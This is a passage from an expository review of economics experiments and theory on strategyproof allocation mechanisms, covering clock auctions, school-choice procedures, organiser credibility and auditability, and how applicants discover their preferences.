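In a clock auction, unlike a sealed auction, the bidder watches the price rise, decides at each price whether to stay in, and sees when her rivals leave. Only deciding at each price makes honesty obviously dominant. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, describe an experiment that added intermediate versions of the auction to separate the effects of these three features.

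In one version, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock while the computer dropped each bidder out at the price she had submitted. They could do nothing while they watched, so this was still a sealed auction. In another version, they bid live but could not see their rivals leave. The table uses Zhang's figures for how much each step reduced the gap in honest bidding between Li's two auctions.

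| Version | Obviously strategyproof? | Share of the gap closed by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | No | – |
| Sealed bids, then a clock to watch | No | About 50% |
| Live bidding, rivals' exits hidden | Yes | 12% (not significant) |
| Live bidding, rivals' exits shown | Yes | Almost 40% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from two changes that are irrelevant under Li's theory. If obviousness were the main cause, most of the improvement should have come when bidders began to bid live.

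Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people don't look for a dominant strategy and so don't notice one, however obvious it is. They have to discover it from feedback, and how much they learn depends on how the feedback is presented. Suppose a bidder values the object at $10, bids $13 and wins at $12. If she watches a clock, she sees the price pass $10 and keep rising while she is still in the auction. A table of bids contains the same information, but she may learn less from it.

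The analysis also suggests that people quickly realise that bidding too little is a mistake, but don't realise that bidding too much is also a mistake. A clock leads them to consider possible bids starting with the lowest, which counteracts the tendency to overbid.

Zhang's related explanation is that a clock draws bidders' attention to the easy comparison between neighbouring bids, even when they only watch it. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this from learning by feedback, because people who submitted sealed bids saw the clock only after they had bid.

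The benefit of seeing rivals leave is harder to explain, because a bidder learns nothing from a rival's departure about what the object is worth to her. Yet Zhang cites an experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin with a similar result for auctions of several items. When the price rose during the auction, people bid more honestly if they could see rivals drop out.

The decomposition may also understate the value of live bidding for people who take part only once. A clock that runs after the bids are in can't improve anyone's first bid, and its benefits arrived a round or two later than those of live bidding. That delay hardly matters to someone who bids every week, but a family that applies to high school once would get the feedback too late. Li's one-round serial dictatorship is closer to the family's situation, and taking turns helped immediately there.

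### Picking again after a rejection

Taking turns works when a single order decides who chooses first, but most school systems have no such order. Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov therefore designed procedures in which everyone picks an option from a menu at the same time. Each pick is tentative. A person loses hers if someone with a stronger claim picks the same option, and she then picks again from a smaller menu. The procedure ends when nobody loses a pick.

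Suppose Ben, Ann and Cal choose dormitory rooms under serial dictatorship, in that order. Ben and Ann rank the rooms X, Y, Z from best to worst, and Cal ranks them Y, X, Z.

1. All three see every room. Ben and Ann pick X, and Cal picks Y. Ben has priority, so Ann loses X.
2. Ann now sees Y and Z and picks Y. She has priority over Cal, so he loses it.
3. Cal's menu contains only Z, and he takes it.

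Honest lists would have produced the same assignment. But as with lists, honesty is not obviously dominant, because Cal's honest first pick left him with Z, while picking X first could get him X if Ann and Ben wanted other rooms.

Bó and Hakimov tested these procedures in a 2024 study, and Zhang reports the rates of honest play. The results for top trading cycles depend on whether priorities are acyclic, meaning they contain none of the circular rankings that prevent obvious strategyproofness.

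| Rule | Full list | Pick again if rejected | Obviously strategyproof version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, cyclic priorities | 35% | 55% | None exists |
| Top trading cycles, acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |

Picking again made people significantly more honest under top trading cycles, even with cyclic priorities, for which no obviously strategyproof version exists. Under serial dictatorship, the increase in honesty was small and could be due to chance. People still received significantly better objects, judged by their true preferences, so more of the remaining mistakes must have been harmless.

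Participants played more honestly in the obviously strategyproof versions, which is evidence that obviousness helps here even though it did little in the auctions. But they received no better objects than they did by picking again. The honesty rates are also not fully comparable, because someone who takes a single turn has fewer chances to make a mistake than someone who ranks every option.

A school district would also learn less about what families prefer than it would from full lists, because a student who keeps her first pick reveals her favourite but not how she ranks the other schools. Some of the information in a full list may be false, though.

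In an earlier experiment, published in 2020, Bó and Hakimov tested a similar version of deferred acceptance. Participants applied to one college at a time, learned whether it had rejected them, and applied to another if it had. Some participants also saw each college's current cut-off after every step. *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) reports that both versions led to more honest applications and more stable matches than submitting a full ranked list did. Most of the improvement came from applying step by step, not from seeing the cut-offs.

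Bó and Hakimov attribute this result to feedback during the procedure. Someone who skips her favourite college for a safer one, and is turned down there, learns at once that her plan has failed and can still apply to her favourite. With a list, she would have had to plan for that rejection in advance. Obviousness can't explain the result, because honest applications are not even a dominant strategy in the step-by-step version, since other applicants could react to what a participant does.

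Other step-by-step versions of deferred acceptance have been less successful. In an experiment by Federico Echenique, Alistair Wilson and Leeat Yariv, participants often skipped potential partners, and only about half of the final matches were stable.

### When better steps don't produce better outcomes

Asking participants for many small decisions also gives them many chances to make a mistake. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had pairs of students divide 20 units of a good, much as two teaching assistants might divide 20 hours of tutoring. Each student had an ideal amount and earned less the further her share was from it.

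All the procedures were designed to produce the same outcome. If both students want 10 units or fewer, or both want 10 or more, each gets 10. Otherwise, the student whose ideal is closer to 10 gets that ideal amount, and the other gets the rest of the 20 units. With ideals of 17 and 5, for example, they get 15 and 5. This rule is strategyproof if both students simply state their ideals.

The obviously strategyproof version starts both students at 10 and asks each to request 9, 10 or 11. If one requests 9 and the other 11, the split moves to those amounts. It then keeps moving one unit at a time in the same direction until one of them stops it. An honest student moves towards her ideal and stops when she gets there.

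| Procedure | Pairs that reached the intended outcome |
|---|---|
| Both state an amount at the same time | 49% |
| One states an amount, and the other sees it before answering | 54% |
| Step by step, obviously strategyproof | 44% |
| Both state an amount, with live feedback | 74% |

The obviously strategyproof version did no better than asking both students for an amount, and the small difference could be due to chance. However, about 68 percent of the individual decisions students made in it were consistent with honesty, whereas only 35 percent of students who stated an amount directly gave their exact ideal.

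When the split was moving towards their ideal, participants let it continue at least 93 percent of the time. But only 57 percent made the right request at the first step, and 61 percent of those who reached their ideal stopped there. Small error rates add up over a long sequence. If two people each have a 95 percent chance of getting each step right, both will get through six steps without a mistake only about 54 percent of the time.

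Accumulated errors don't explain the whole result. The step-by-step procedure reached the intended outcome in 72 percent of cases that needed only one step and 30 percent of those that needed more. But when students stated amounts directly, the rate fell just as sharply between the same two groups of cases, from 83 to 32 percent. Direct reporting also allowed more room for error in the easy cases. If both students wanted less than 10, for instance, any two reports of 10 or less gave the right split.

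The live-feedback version worked best, although its incentives were formally the same as the direct version's. Students moved a cursor to choose an amount and saw their partner's current choice and the resulting split. Only the final positions counted. The honest report was always a best response, but a false report that had looked just as good often stopped being one as the partner's cursor moved. In 73 percent of rounds, only the honest report was a best response to everything the partner tried.

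However, only 24 people used this version. Participants in every version also knew their partner's ideal amount, whereas families applying to schools know far less about each other.

Chernulich and colleagues tested another stop-or-continue procedure with 200 students at the University of Osaka. In groups of five, each person started with one of five objects arranged along a line, like work shifts ordered by time of day. Each person had a favourite and, on either side of it, liked objects less the further away they were.

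Some groups traded using top trading cycles, and others used a rule called the Crawler, in which two neighbours swap if each prefers what the other has. Under each rule, some participants ranked all the objects at once and others chose step by step. The researchers picked starting positions and preferences so that honest play would produce the same assignment in all four versions. They measured how well participants did as a share of what honest play would have achieved.

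| Rule | Full ranking | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles | 86% | 80% |
| The Crawler | 81% | 93% |

Only the step-by-step Crawler is obviously strategyproof. Asking for one choice at a time made results worse under top trading cycles, so this format alone is not enough to improve them. Participants in both step-by-step versions found out when someone else had taken the object they had chosen, so this feedback doesn't explain the difference either.

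The two versions require different kinds of decision. Under the Crawler, a participant decides whether to keep her object or try for the next one along, and trying is safe as long as she likes the next one better. Under top trading cycles, she may choose her favourite, lose it when two other people trade, and end up with the object she started with. She could sometimes have got something better by choosing a nearer object, but she can't tell in advance when. In the step-by-step versions, 94 percent of first choices were honest under the Crawler and 52 percent under top trading cycles.

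The evidence for the Crawler is not conclusive. Participants were honest at every step only 63 percent of the time with the Crawler, compared with 66 percent for full rankings under top trading cycles. The researchers ran only two sessions of each version, and once they allowed for similarities among people in the same session, the Crawler's advantage over these full rankings was no longer statistically significant.

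It is unclear why one obviously strategyproof procedure succeeded in Osaka and another failed in the rationing experiment. One possible reason is that either student could end the rationing procedure for both, so one mistake fixed both shares. Under the Crawler, by contrast, someone who stops too early leaves the others free to keep trading.

### What it would take to run them

Taking turns becomes slow when many people have to choose. Li's participants, in groups of four, needed about 40 seconds per game, but if 70,000 applicants in a large city each had one minute, the process would take 49 days without a break.

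Procedures with repeated picks are faster because everyone acts at the same time, but anyone who loses a pick has to come back and choose again. Parents who work long shifts or have poor internet access may miss a round, so the organiser needs a rule for choosing on their behalf. The organiser could ask every family for a backup list, but then families would face the ranking problem again.

A limit on the number of rounds also gives an applicant who might run out of them a reason to try a safe school early, just as a short list gives her a reason to leave out a long shot.

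Showing people each other's provisional choices gives them more ways to act strategically. In the rationing experiment, the cursor positions mostly matched the final reports, but the students were anonymous strangers playing for small sums. In a real match, a group of strong applicants could hold places on a popular course to discourage others, then switch just before the deadline and leave those places to their friends.

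Some admissions systems already work this way. Brazil's national system for public universities publishes provisional cut-offs over several days and lets applicants change their choices until the application period ends. In China's Inner Mongolia region, applicants can see where they stand and revise their choices online. The highest scorers have the earliest deadlines, so lower-scoring applicants have time to react to the high scorers' final choices. Brown and colleagues also mention that Wake County, North Carolina, has given families similar feedback.

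These systems show that large numbers of applicants can practically make repeated choices online. They provide little evidence about honesty, because nobody knows the applicants' true preferences. Chernulich and colleagues cite research by Binglin Gong and Yingzhi Liang showing that a dynamic procedure used in Chinese college admissions can handle complexity better than either deferred or immediate acceptance. But when only the choices in place at the deadline count, an applicant near a cut-off still has to guess who might switch at the last minute, and she may settle for a safer course.

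## Whether participants believe the organiser

The case for honest reporting assumes that the organiser runs the procedure it has announced. A mother may understand that a false list can't help her under deferred acceptance and still doubt that her district is using deferred acceptance. If she is right, an honest list may not be her best choice.

### Parents who tried to outwit "the system"

In 2012, Denver and New Orleans launched central matches that covered both district-run and charter schools. Families could rank up to five schools in Denver and eight in New Orleans, but most listed three or fewer. Gross, DeArmond and Denice (2015), in *Common Enrollment, Parents, and School Choice*, spoke to 69 parents in the two cities. Some had kept their lists short on purpose, although they had heard that they should fill the form. They feared that if they listed an unpopular school, even in fourth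 or fifth place, "the system" would skip their higher choices and use their child to fill an empty seat.

Under deferred acceptance, a child's application reaches the fifth school on her list only after all four schools above it have turned her down, so listing a fifth school can't hurt her chances at the first four. But if the district cheated by passing over a school that should have admitted her, a short list would offer some protection. A family that lists A and then B, and gets B, can't tell whether A was really full. If the family lists only A, the district can't assign the child to B and claim to have followed the list.

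The protection carries a risk of going unmatched. In Denver, 93 percent of applicants who listed one school got a match, compared with over 97 percent of those who listed five. These were different families, so the gap doesn't show how much a longer list would have helped any one of them. Denver children without a match at least had a default school, unlike those in New Orleans.

The interviews can't show how common the suspicion was, because the researchers recruited parents through a school fair, an advocacy group and the Denver district's parent office, and some parents listed few schools because they liked few. But the suspicion had some basis in experience. Before the central match, assertive or well-connected parents could get places outside the normal admissions process. In the first year of the New Orleans match, some schools that were short of students bypassed it and enrolled families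 directly. Administrators in both cities thought the new procedure was fairer and more transparent than the old one, while parents complained that "the computer" made the decision.

### Assurances that were wrong

American medical students had good reason to doubt the organisers of the residency match. The organisers initially assured students that it was safe to rank hospitals honestly, but hospitals made the offers until the late 1990s, so students could sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

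Suppose Ann prefers hospital X to Y and Ben prefers Y to X, while X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ann. If the students apply to the hospitals, both get their first choice. If the hospitals make the offers, X makes an offer to Ben and Y makes one to Ann. Neither student receives a better offer, so both end up with their second choice.

Now suppose Ann lists only X. She turns Y down, so Y makes an offer to Ben, who drops X for Y. X then makes an offer to Ann, and she gets her favourite by leaving out a hospital she would have accepted. This is risky, because if Ben had preferred X, Ann would have had no job.

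Students could once have discovered this from the match's own materials, which included an example with four hospitals and eight applicants that shows how the hospital-offering version disadvantages students. A physician who blogs as the Sheriff of Sodium reproduces it in *1979 NRMP Matching Example*. After Kevin Williams criticised the algorithm in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the organisers responded by removing the example and the detailed description from the materials they gave students, according to the blogger's *The Match, Part 3* (2020). The blogger, a harsh critic of the match, suggests in *The Match, Part 4* (2021) that the organisers ignored Williams because they feared that a pro-student algorithm would make hospitals leave the match.

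Williams raised the issue again in 1995, in an exchange with Elliott Peranson and Richard Randlett in *Academic Medicine*. Student groups then pressed the organisers to change either the algorithm or the advice. The organisers commissioned Alvin Roth to redesign the algorithm, and the new version, in which students apply to hospitals, began in 1998.

The old assurance was nearly right in practice, though it did not hold in every case. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, found that the opportunities for manipulation were "surprisingly small", largely because each applicant interviews at only a small fraction of the programmes. Ann's trick works only if her refusal sets off a chain of offers that leads back to her, and such chains are rare when lists are short. But students could not have known this before someone analysed the lists.

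Li mentions a similar case in advertising, where Google's promotional materials for its auctions appeared to imply that honest bidding was safe when it was not. These auctions sell several advertising positions at once, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80, a click is worth $10 to you, and your rivals bid $8 and $2. If you bid honestly, at $10, you get the top position, pay $8 a click and gain $200. If you bid $5, you get the second position, pay $2 a click and gain $640.

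In both cases, the organiser gave participants a misleading account of the procedure's incentives. An organiser can also announce a strategyproof procedure and then not follow it.

### The invented bid

Suppose Ann bids $100 in a sealed second-price auction and Ben bids $60. Ann should pay $60, but the auctioneer charges her $99 and tells her that somebody bid $99. Ann knows only her own bid, that she won and what she paid. What she knows is consistent with the rules, because a rival could have bid $99.

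In *Credible Mechanisms*, Akbarpour and Li (2018) call an auctioneer's departure from the rules safe if every participant's experience has an innocent explanation, meaning that it could also have occurred had the auctioneer followed the rules. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by making any safe departure. The sealed second-price auction is not credible, because the auctioneer can raise the price at no risk by inventing a bid.

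Auctioneers do take advantage of this. Akbarpour and Li quote one from Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. They also quote a 2017 trade newsletter that described online advertising firms raising the minimum price after bids came in. The practice persisted because neither buyers nor publishers saw all the data.

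A bidder who expects the organiser to invent a bid just below hers has good reason to bid less than her true value. If Ann values the item at $100 and thinks she will pay almost whatever she bids, a bid of $100 gains her next to nothing, while a bid of $80 gains her about $20 if she still wins. Distrust should therefore lead people to bid too little. Participants in laboratory second-price auctions usually bid too much, so distrust is unlikely to be the main cause of their mistakes.

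If all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the auctioneer could not invent a bid. But bidders often want to keep their bids private, and auctioneers want to make collusion harder. Akbarpour and Li therefore assume that the auctioneer speaks to each bidder separately, as if by telephone.

A first-price auction is credible even then, because the winner pays her own bid and can check the amount. But honest bidding is not a good strategy there, since a bidder who offers her full value gains nothing by winning.

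An auction with a rising price is both credible and strategyproof. To see why, suppose Ann and Ben are bidding for an object that is worth nothing to the auctioneer, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100. The auctioneer starts the price at $50, the minimum price that brings in the most revenue on average. Ben drops out at $60. The auctioneer can now sell to Ann for $60, or pretend that Ben is still bidding and let the price rise.

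The auctioneer knows that Ann's value is at least $60, but not how much higher it is. If she aims for $80, there is an even chance that Ann will drop out first and the object will go unsold, so her average revenue is $40. If she aims for $70, the chance of a sale is three-quarters and her average revenue is $52.50. She does better by stopping at $60, which Ann is sure to pay. In the sealed auction, however, she has already seen Ann's bid of $100 and can safely charge $99.

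| Auction | Needs only one sealed bid from each person? | Strategyproof? | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rising price | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximises revenue and charges only the winner can't be sealed-bid, strategyproof and credible all at once. Among such auctions, only the rising-price auction is both strategyproof and credible. The proof assumes that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the auctioneer cares only about revenue, so the result doesn't rule out cheating by an auctioneer who wants a friend to win.

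Li considered an organiser who deals with each participant privately and can make only promises that the participant would be certain to notice if broken. Such an organiser can implement exactly those allocation rules that have an obviously strategyproof version. Bidders in a rising-clock auction therefore do not have to trust the auctioneer or reason case by case. In principle, greater trust could partly explain why people bid more honestly in clock auctions.

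### Wrong matches that nobody notices

School districts don't maximise revenue, and parents may not know what officials want. Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, therefore makes no assumption about the organiser's motives and asks which departures from the announced rules, deliberate or accidental, would go unnoticed. Participants in this model see the final assignment and know everyone's priorities, but they don't see each other's preference lists.

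In the example of Ann and Ben, suppose the organiser promises the version in which students apply, but secretly lets the hospitals make the offers. Ann gets Y and sees that Ben got X. Since X prefers Ben to her, she can assume that he also wanted X and was chosen over her. Ben can assume the same about Ann and Y. Both lost their first choice because of the switch, but neither has any evidence that the organiser broke the promise.

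Möller calls a mechanism transparent if at least one participant would detect any departure from it. Among strategyproof mechanisms that always produce a stable or an efficient assignment, the only transparent ones are those in which participants in effect take turns choosing. (An assignment is efficient if no other would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.)

Deferred acceptance limits what an organiser can do without being caught. Möller proves that a departure from it is undetectable only if the resulting assignments are always stable. Ann would notice, for example, if an official gave a seat she wanted to someone with lower priority. Top trading cycles doesn't protect its main advantage, efficiency, in the same way. If Ann and Ben each have priority at the school the other wants, the organiser can skip their trade, and each will assume that the other didn't want to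 swap. When Boston chose between the two procedures in 2005, its committee objected that trading behind the scenes would make assignments less transparent.

If Ann and Ben were the only two students, they could uncover these departures by comparing their lists. In a larger match, comparing two lists may not be enough. In *Auditability in School Choice*, Grigoryan and Möller (2024) calculated how many applicants would have to pool their private information to detect any possible departure.

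If a school place is wrongly assigned under serial dictatorship, two students can always prove it together. One is the first student in the order who got the wrong school, and the other is the student who has the place she should have had. Their reports are enough because the first student chose earlier and wanted that place. Two applicants are also enough under immediate acceptance, even though honest reporting can hurt applicants under that procedure.

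Under deferred acceptance, it may take every applicant. Add a third student, Cal, and a third school, Z. X's priority order is now Ben, Cal, Ann, and Y's is Ann, Cal, Ben. Cal wants Z and has top priority there. If everyone is honest, all three get their favourites. Suppose the district instead puts Ann at Y and Ben at X. They compare lists and discover that each wanted the other's place. But there is still an innocent explanation:

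1. Cal might have applied to X first and displaced Ann.
2. Ann would then have applied to Y and displaced Ben.
3. Ben would have applied to X and displaced Cal, who would have ended up at Z.

Only Cal's list can rule this out. In a city with thousands of applicants, any of the others might have set off such a chain, so Ann and Ben would need to see everyone else's list. This is a worst case, and many errors would be much easier to find. Top trading cycles also does badly by this measure.

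### Letting applicants check

A school district can make its assignments easier to check without publishing any student's preference list. A student may question whether the organiser computed her assignment correctly, or whether it used the promised procedure at all. Hakimov and Raghavan treat these questions separately in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*.

Participants can use published cut-offs to check that their assignments are correct. If Ann knows the lowest score that each school admitted, she can check that she got her favourite among the schools whose cut-offs she met. She can also check her assignment if the organiser asks her to name one school at a time, because she learns from the responses which schools are still open to her. To show that it used the procedure it promised, the organiser has to combine the two methods. Hakimov and Raghavan show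 how to do this for deferred acceptance, immediate acceptance and top trading cycles, and report strong support for their solutions in a laboratory experiment. However, people who can detect a wrong assignment may still fail to submit an honest list.

Publishing cut-offs could also encourage misreporting. Applicants can see from the previous year's figures which schools look out of reach, and they often demote or omit such schools. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) cites a study by Haeringer and colleagues in which the way organisers framed information about admission chances had large but widely varying effects on the lists people submitted. A district that publishes cut-offs to win parents' trust should therefore also remind them that it is safe to list a school their child is unlikely to get into.

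None of these checks can help if the scores themselves are wrong, because a student who sees only the cut-offs can't tell that another applicant's score is false. In 2020, Boston discovered that it had mistakenly rejected dozens of students from its most prestigious exam schools, after a tutor noticed that one student's grades did not match the official admissions scores. A similar error occurred in 2023 despite an external audit. In the American college bribery scandal of 2019, officials helped applicants with fabricated athletic credentials.

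Outside auditors can examine such records. An audit of Chicago's admissions for 2016–2017 found privileged treatment, documentation errors and extra screening of applicants. Parents who hear about such findings may trust the system less for a while, even if the audit leads to improvements.

### Does distrust make people less honest?

There is very little causal evidence on this question. In the Denver and New Orleans interviews, some parents gave distrust as a reason for short lists, but people don't always know or report their real reasons. In the residency experiment, too few students doubted the algorithm for the researchers to measure the effect of that doubt. Guillen and Hing guessed that correct advice had made their participants suspicious, but the difference they were trying to explain could have been due to chance. Rees-Jones and Shorrer do not list distrust among the explanations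 in their review. A planned experiment, *Opaque Admissions*, will study how people rank programmes when they know past admission thresholds but not how the system processes their lists. It may reveal more about uncertainty over the rules than about suspicion that officials break them.

Existing laboratory experiments are poorly suited to measuring distrust. Experimental economists generally don't deceive participants, and a computer runs the match, so participants have little reason to suspect cheating. The high rates of misreporting in these experiments therefore suggest that distrust is not necessary for misreporting, but they don't show how much distrust adds to misreporting in a city where parents suspect the district of trying to fill unpopular schools.

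A better experiment would give the organiser a reason to cheat. Participants would rank schools with assigned payments, and another participant would run the match and earn a bonus for filling an unpopular school. Before submitting their lists, participants would say which list would be best if the organiser followed the rules, and how likely they thought the organiser was to follow them. A wrong answer about the best list would mean that the participant had misunderstood the procedure, whether or not they trusted the organiser. Participants who identified the best list but expected cheating, and then left out the unpopular school, would be acting on distrust.

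The researchers could then randomly choose half of the groups and promise participants in those groups that they will be able to check the result. If distrust contributes to misreporting, the promise should increase honest reporting mainly among people who understand the rule. The researchers should show the cut-offs only after everyone has submitted a list, so that participants don't have something new to strategise about.

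A school district could run a simpler version by telling a random selection of families that independent auditors will check the match. Researchers could then count how many families in each group added a less popular school at the bottom of their lists. This would test the fear that parents described in Denver and New Orleans, and researchers would not need to know anyone's true preferences.

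## When people do not yet know what they prefer

Under a strategyproof rule, an applicant can't do better than to report her true preferences, but the rule doesn't help her find out what they are. To find out, she may have to visit schools, read prospectuses and talk to current students, and she can't investigate everything. *Information Acquisition and Provision in School Choice* (Chen and He, 2020) mentions a 600-page New York City high school directory that covered nearly 700 programmes. An honest and sensible family may therefore submit a list that is partly guesswork.

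Suppose Ann knows school Y well and, on what she knows now, would rank it above school X. Visiting X would cost her 1 in time and effort, and might reveal that X is worth 4 more to her than Y. If p is the chance that X would admit her and q is the chance that the visit reveals this gain, the visit is worth on average

4pq − 1.

Visiting X is worthwhile for Ann only if pq is greater than one quarter, where p is her chance of admission to X. If q is one half, she should visit only if p is above 50 percent. If p is 40 percent, she should stay at home and rank Y first.

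Under a strategyproof rule, Ann's odds of admission should affect which schools she looks into, but not how she ranks the schools she already knows. So an applicant with poor odds at a selective school may sensibly rank it low without looking into it, and her list will resemble that of someone who ranks it low because she thinks she would waste her first choice on a school unlikely to admit her.

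Partial research can also produce lists that look false. *Costly information acquisition in centralized matching markets* (Hakimov, Kübler and Pan, 2023) analyses a student who learns about universities by comparing them. Suppose her favourite of three universities is worth 12 to her, her second choice 6 and her last choice nothing, but she doesn't know which is which, so each is worth 6 on average. She pays to compare X with Y and finds that she prefers X. X's average value rises to 10, Y's falls to 2, and that of Z, which she hasn't examined, stays at 6, so her honest list is X, Z, Y.

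But three complete orders are still equally likely: Z, X, Y; X, Z, Y; and X, Y, Z. Only one of them matches her list, so two times out of three, a researcher who knew her full tastes would conclude that she had misreported, even though she ranked the universities as well as she could.

### Offers that arrive early

Germany's university admissions system lets researchers test whether real applicants are still working out their preferences. The system runs the first stages of deferred acceptance in real time (Grenet, He and Kübler, 2022, *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*). Students can receive several offers during the process, and an early offer doesn't expire while they wait for others. Some offers therefore arrive before students have settled on a final ranking.

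Grenet and colleagues found that students accepted early offers more often than later ones, even though the early offers were not more desirable. If students already knew their preferences, the date of an offer shouldn't affect whether they accept it.

The worked example suggests why. An offer from X raises Ann's chance of admission from 40 to 100 percent, so the visit is now worth 2 on average and costs 1. She goes, and half the time she discovers that she prefers X. If the offer had come after she finished her research, she might never have made the visit.

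This comparison is informative only if the timing of offers is unrelated to students' tastes. Students don't choose when an offer reaches them, and Rosmer (2024), in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*, describes the early offers as quasi-random. Rosmer also reproduced the main results with the original software and in a second programming language. That makes a computational error unlikely, but it doesn't show what caused the effect.

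Deadline pressure is a poor explanation, because the early offers stayed open. Grenet and colleagues also support the learning account with survey evidence and a theoretical model. But a student might also feel flattered by an early offer, or might grow attached to a place she has had weeks to imagine, as some theories of loss aversion predict. Records of which programmes students investigated after each offer would help separate learning from attachment.

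Grenet and colleagues argue for procedures that make several offers over time. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016) draws a similar contrast between two American job markets. Medical students must rank hospitals before they have a clear idea of which ones are likely to accept them, so they may not know which are worth investigating further. In the market for academic economists, employers narrow down the candidates through interviews and campus visits and then make offers. Candidates can visit again once they have an offer.

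### Paying to find out

Field data rarely show what research costs an applicant or what she could have learned from it. Chen and He controlled both in a laboratory experiment at the University of Michigan. Three participants competed for three schools with one seat each. School A was worth 100 points (one dollar) to everyone, and C was worth nothing. Each participant had a one-in-five chance, independently of the others, that B was worth 110 points to her; otherwise it was worth 10. After everyone had submitted a list, a lottery decided who had priority.

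A participant who doesn't know her value for B should rank A first, because B is worth only 30 points on average. Under deferred acceptance, learning the value helps her only if it is 110 and she comes first in the lottery, since anyone lower has at most one of the two good schools left. She then gains 10 points. The value is 110 with probability 1/5 and she comes first with probability 1/3, so the information is worth 10 × 1/5 × 1/3, or about 0.67 points.

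Participants stated the most they would pay for information, up to 15 points. A computer then drew a random price, and they bought the information at that price if it was below their limit. Some could pay to learn their own value for B, and others, who already knew their own, could pay to learn their rivals' values.

| Information for sale | Procedure | Value to a risk-neutral participant | Average limit stated |
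|---|---|---|---|
| Own value for B | Deferred acceptance | 0.67 | 4.44 |
| Own value for B | Immediate acceptance | 5.2 to 8 | 6.56 |
| Rivals' values for B | Deferred acceptance | 0 | 2.21 |
| Rivals' values for B | Immediate acceptance | 0 to 0.24 | 4.51 |

The third row is the most relevant to strategyproofness. Under deferred acceptance, a participant's best list doesn't depend on rivals' preferences, yet participants were willing to pay to learn them. Those who misreported more often under deferred acceptance also stated higher price limits, which suggests that some of the demand came from misunderstanding the procedure. Some may also have come from the overbidding common in second-price auctions, which the pricing rule resembles.

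Some participants were simply curious. Chen and He measured this curiosity by asking what people would pay to see a lottery result early, when they could do nothing with the answer. They estimate that curiosity accounts for 21 to 32 percent of the average limits. A larger share, 51 to 71 percent, is associated with participants' guesses about what their rivals would pay. Participants may have been keeping up with their rivals, or they may have assumed that other people were like themselves.

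Forty-four of the 288 participants in the main sample (15 percent) never offered anything for information, though they used it as well as everyone else when they received it free. Under deferred acceptance, telling participants their own values for free raised their earnings by 4.26 points a round. Letting them buy the same information produced no detectable gain, partly because only 30 percent of attempts ended in a purchase.

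Once participants in Chen and He's experiment knew their own values for the schools, 91 to 92 percent ranked the schools honestly under deferred acceptance, and learning their rivals' values made no difference. But in Pais and Pintér's experiment, extra information about others made people less honest. Chen and He point out that their lottery gave participants a chance at nearly every school, whereas fixed priorities can leave a student with no chance at a school, so that where the student ranks it doesn't matter.

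### Searching too much and too little

In Chen and He's experiment, participants learned either everything or nothing. Hakimov and colleagues let participants decide how much to learn. Groups of 12 competed for two seats at each of six universities, all of which ranked students by the same exam score. Participants earned 40 Australian dollars for a place at their favourite, 34 for their second choice and so on down to 10, but they didn't know which university was worth which amount. They could pay a fee to compare two universities, and the same fee again for each university they added to the comparison. The fee was 50 cents in some rounds and $2.30 in others.

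One group of participants submitted full lists under serial dictatorship. Another took turns choosing, and could wait to research universities until they saw which ones still had seats. A third group also submitted lists, but first saw the average cut-off scores from earlier sessions.

Hakimov and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each participant in the first two versions and compared it with the number she took. When research was cheap, participants who submitted lists did too little of it, while those who took turns came close to the best amount. When it was expensive, both groups did too much, and the list group was further off. The shortfall in the cheap rounds should be interpreted with some caution, because nearly everyone there should have researched everything and so could not have done too much.

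Participants who took turns didn't waste money on universities that were already full, and they didn't have to estimate which ones would fill up. A student choosing sixth from a complete list has to guess what five other people will want before she can tell whether a comparison is worth $2.30.

The researchers also judged each list by what the participant had learned, so someone who had examined only two universities was not penalized for misplacing the others. By that standard, 98.6 percent of choices were the best possible when participants took turns, compared with 80.4 percent of lists. With cut-offs the figure was 75.7 percent, probably an underestimate because some harmless reorderings of unreachable universities were counted as errors.

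Some of these errors look more like difficulty ranking options with incomplete knowledge than attempts to game the system. A participant who has compared two universities must place the one she prefers above those she hasn't examined and the other below them, which is not obvious. Hakimov and colleagues report that only 8.2 percent of lists were false among participants who had learned their complete ranking. People who pay for complete information may be more careful in general, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of knowing more.

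Once research spending was subtracted, participants did best when they took turns, next best with cut-offs and worst with lists alone. Taking turns again had an advantage in a follow-up where people paid to learn what each university was worth instead of how it compared with others. In the follow-up, cut-offs saved participants money on research but led to slightly worse places, and the overall benefit of cut-offs was no longer significant.

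### Telling applicants where they stand a chance

Immorlica, Leshno, Lo and Lucier (2020) studied theoretically what happens when applicants want to know their options before doing research that takes effort. According to Hakimov and colleagues' summary, students benefit from knowing which universities would take them, but the market can come to a halt if they wait to find out. Suppose Ann has priority at university X and Ben has priority at university Y. Ann doesn't want to compare the universities until she knows whether Y is open to her, which depends on whether Ben prefers X. Ben is waiting to hear whether Ann prefers Y, so neither of them starts comparing.

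Published cut-offs can break this deadlock, because each student can estimate her options without waiting for the others. They work best if competition is stable from year to year. Hakimov and colleagues cite figures from Ghana, where the correlation between schools' cut-offs in 2007 and 2008 was 0.84 overall but only 0.37 among less selective schools.

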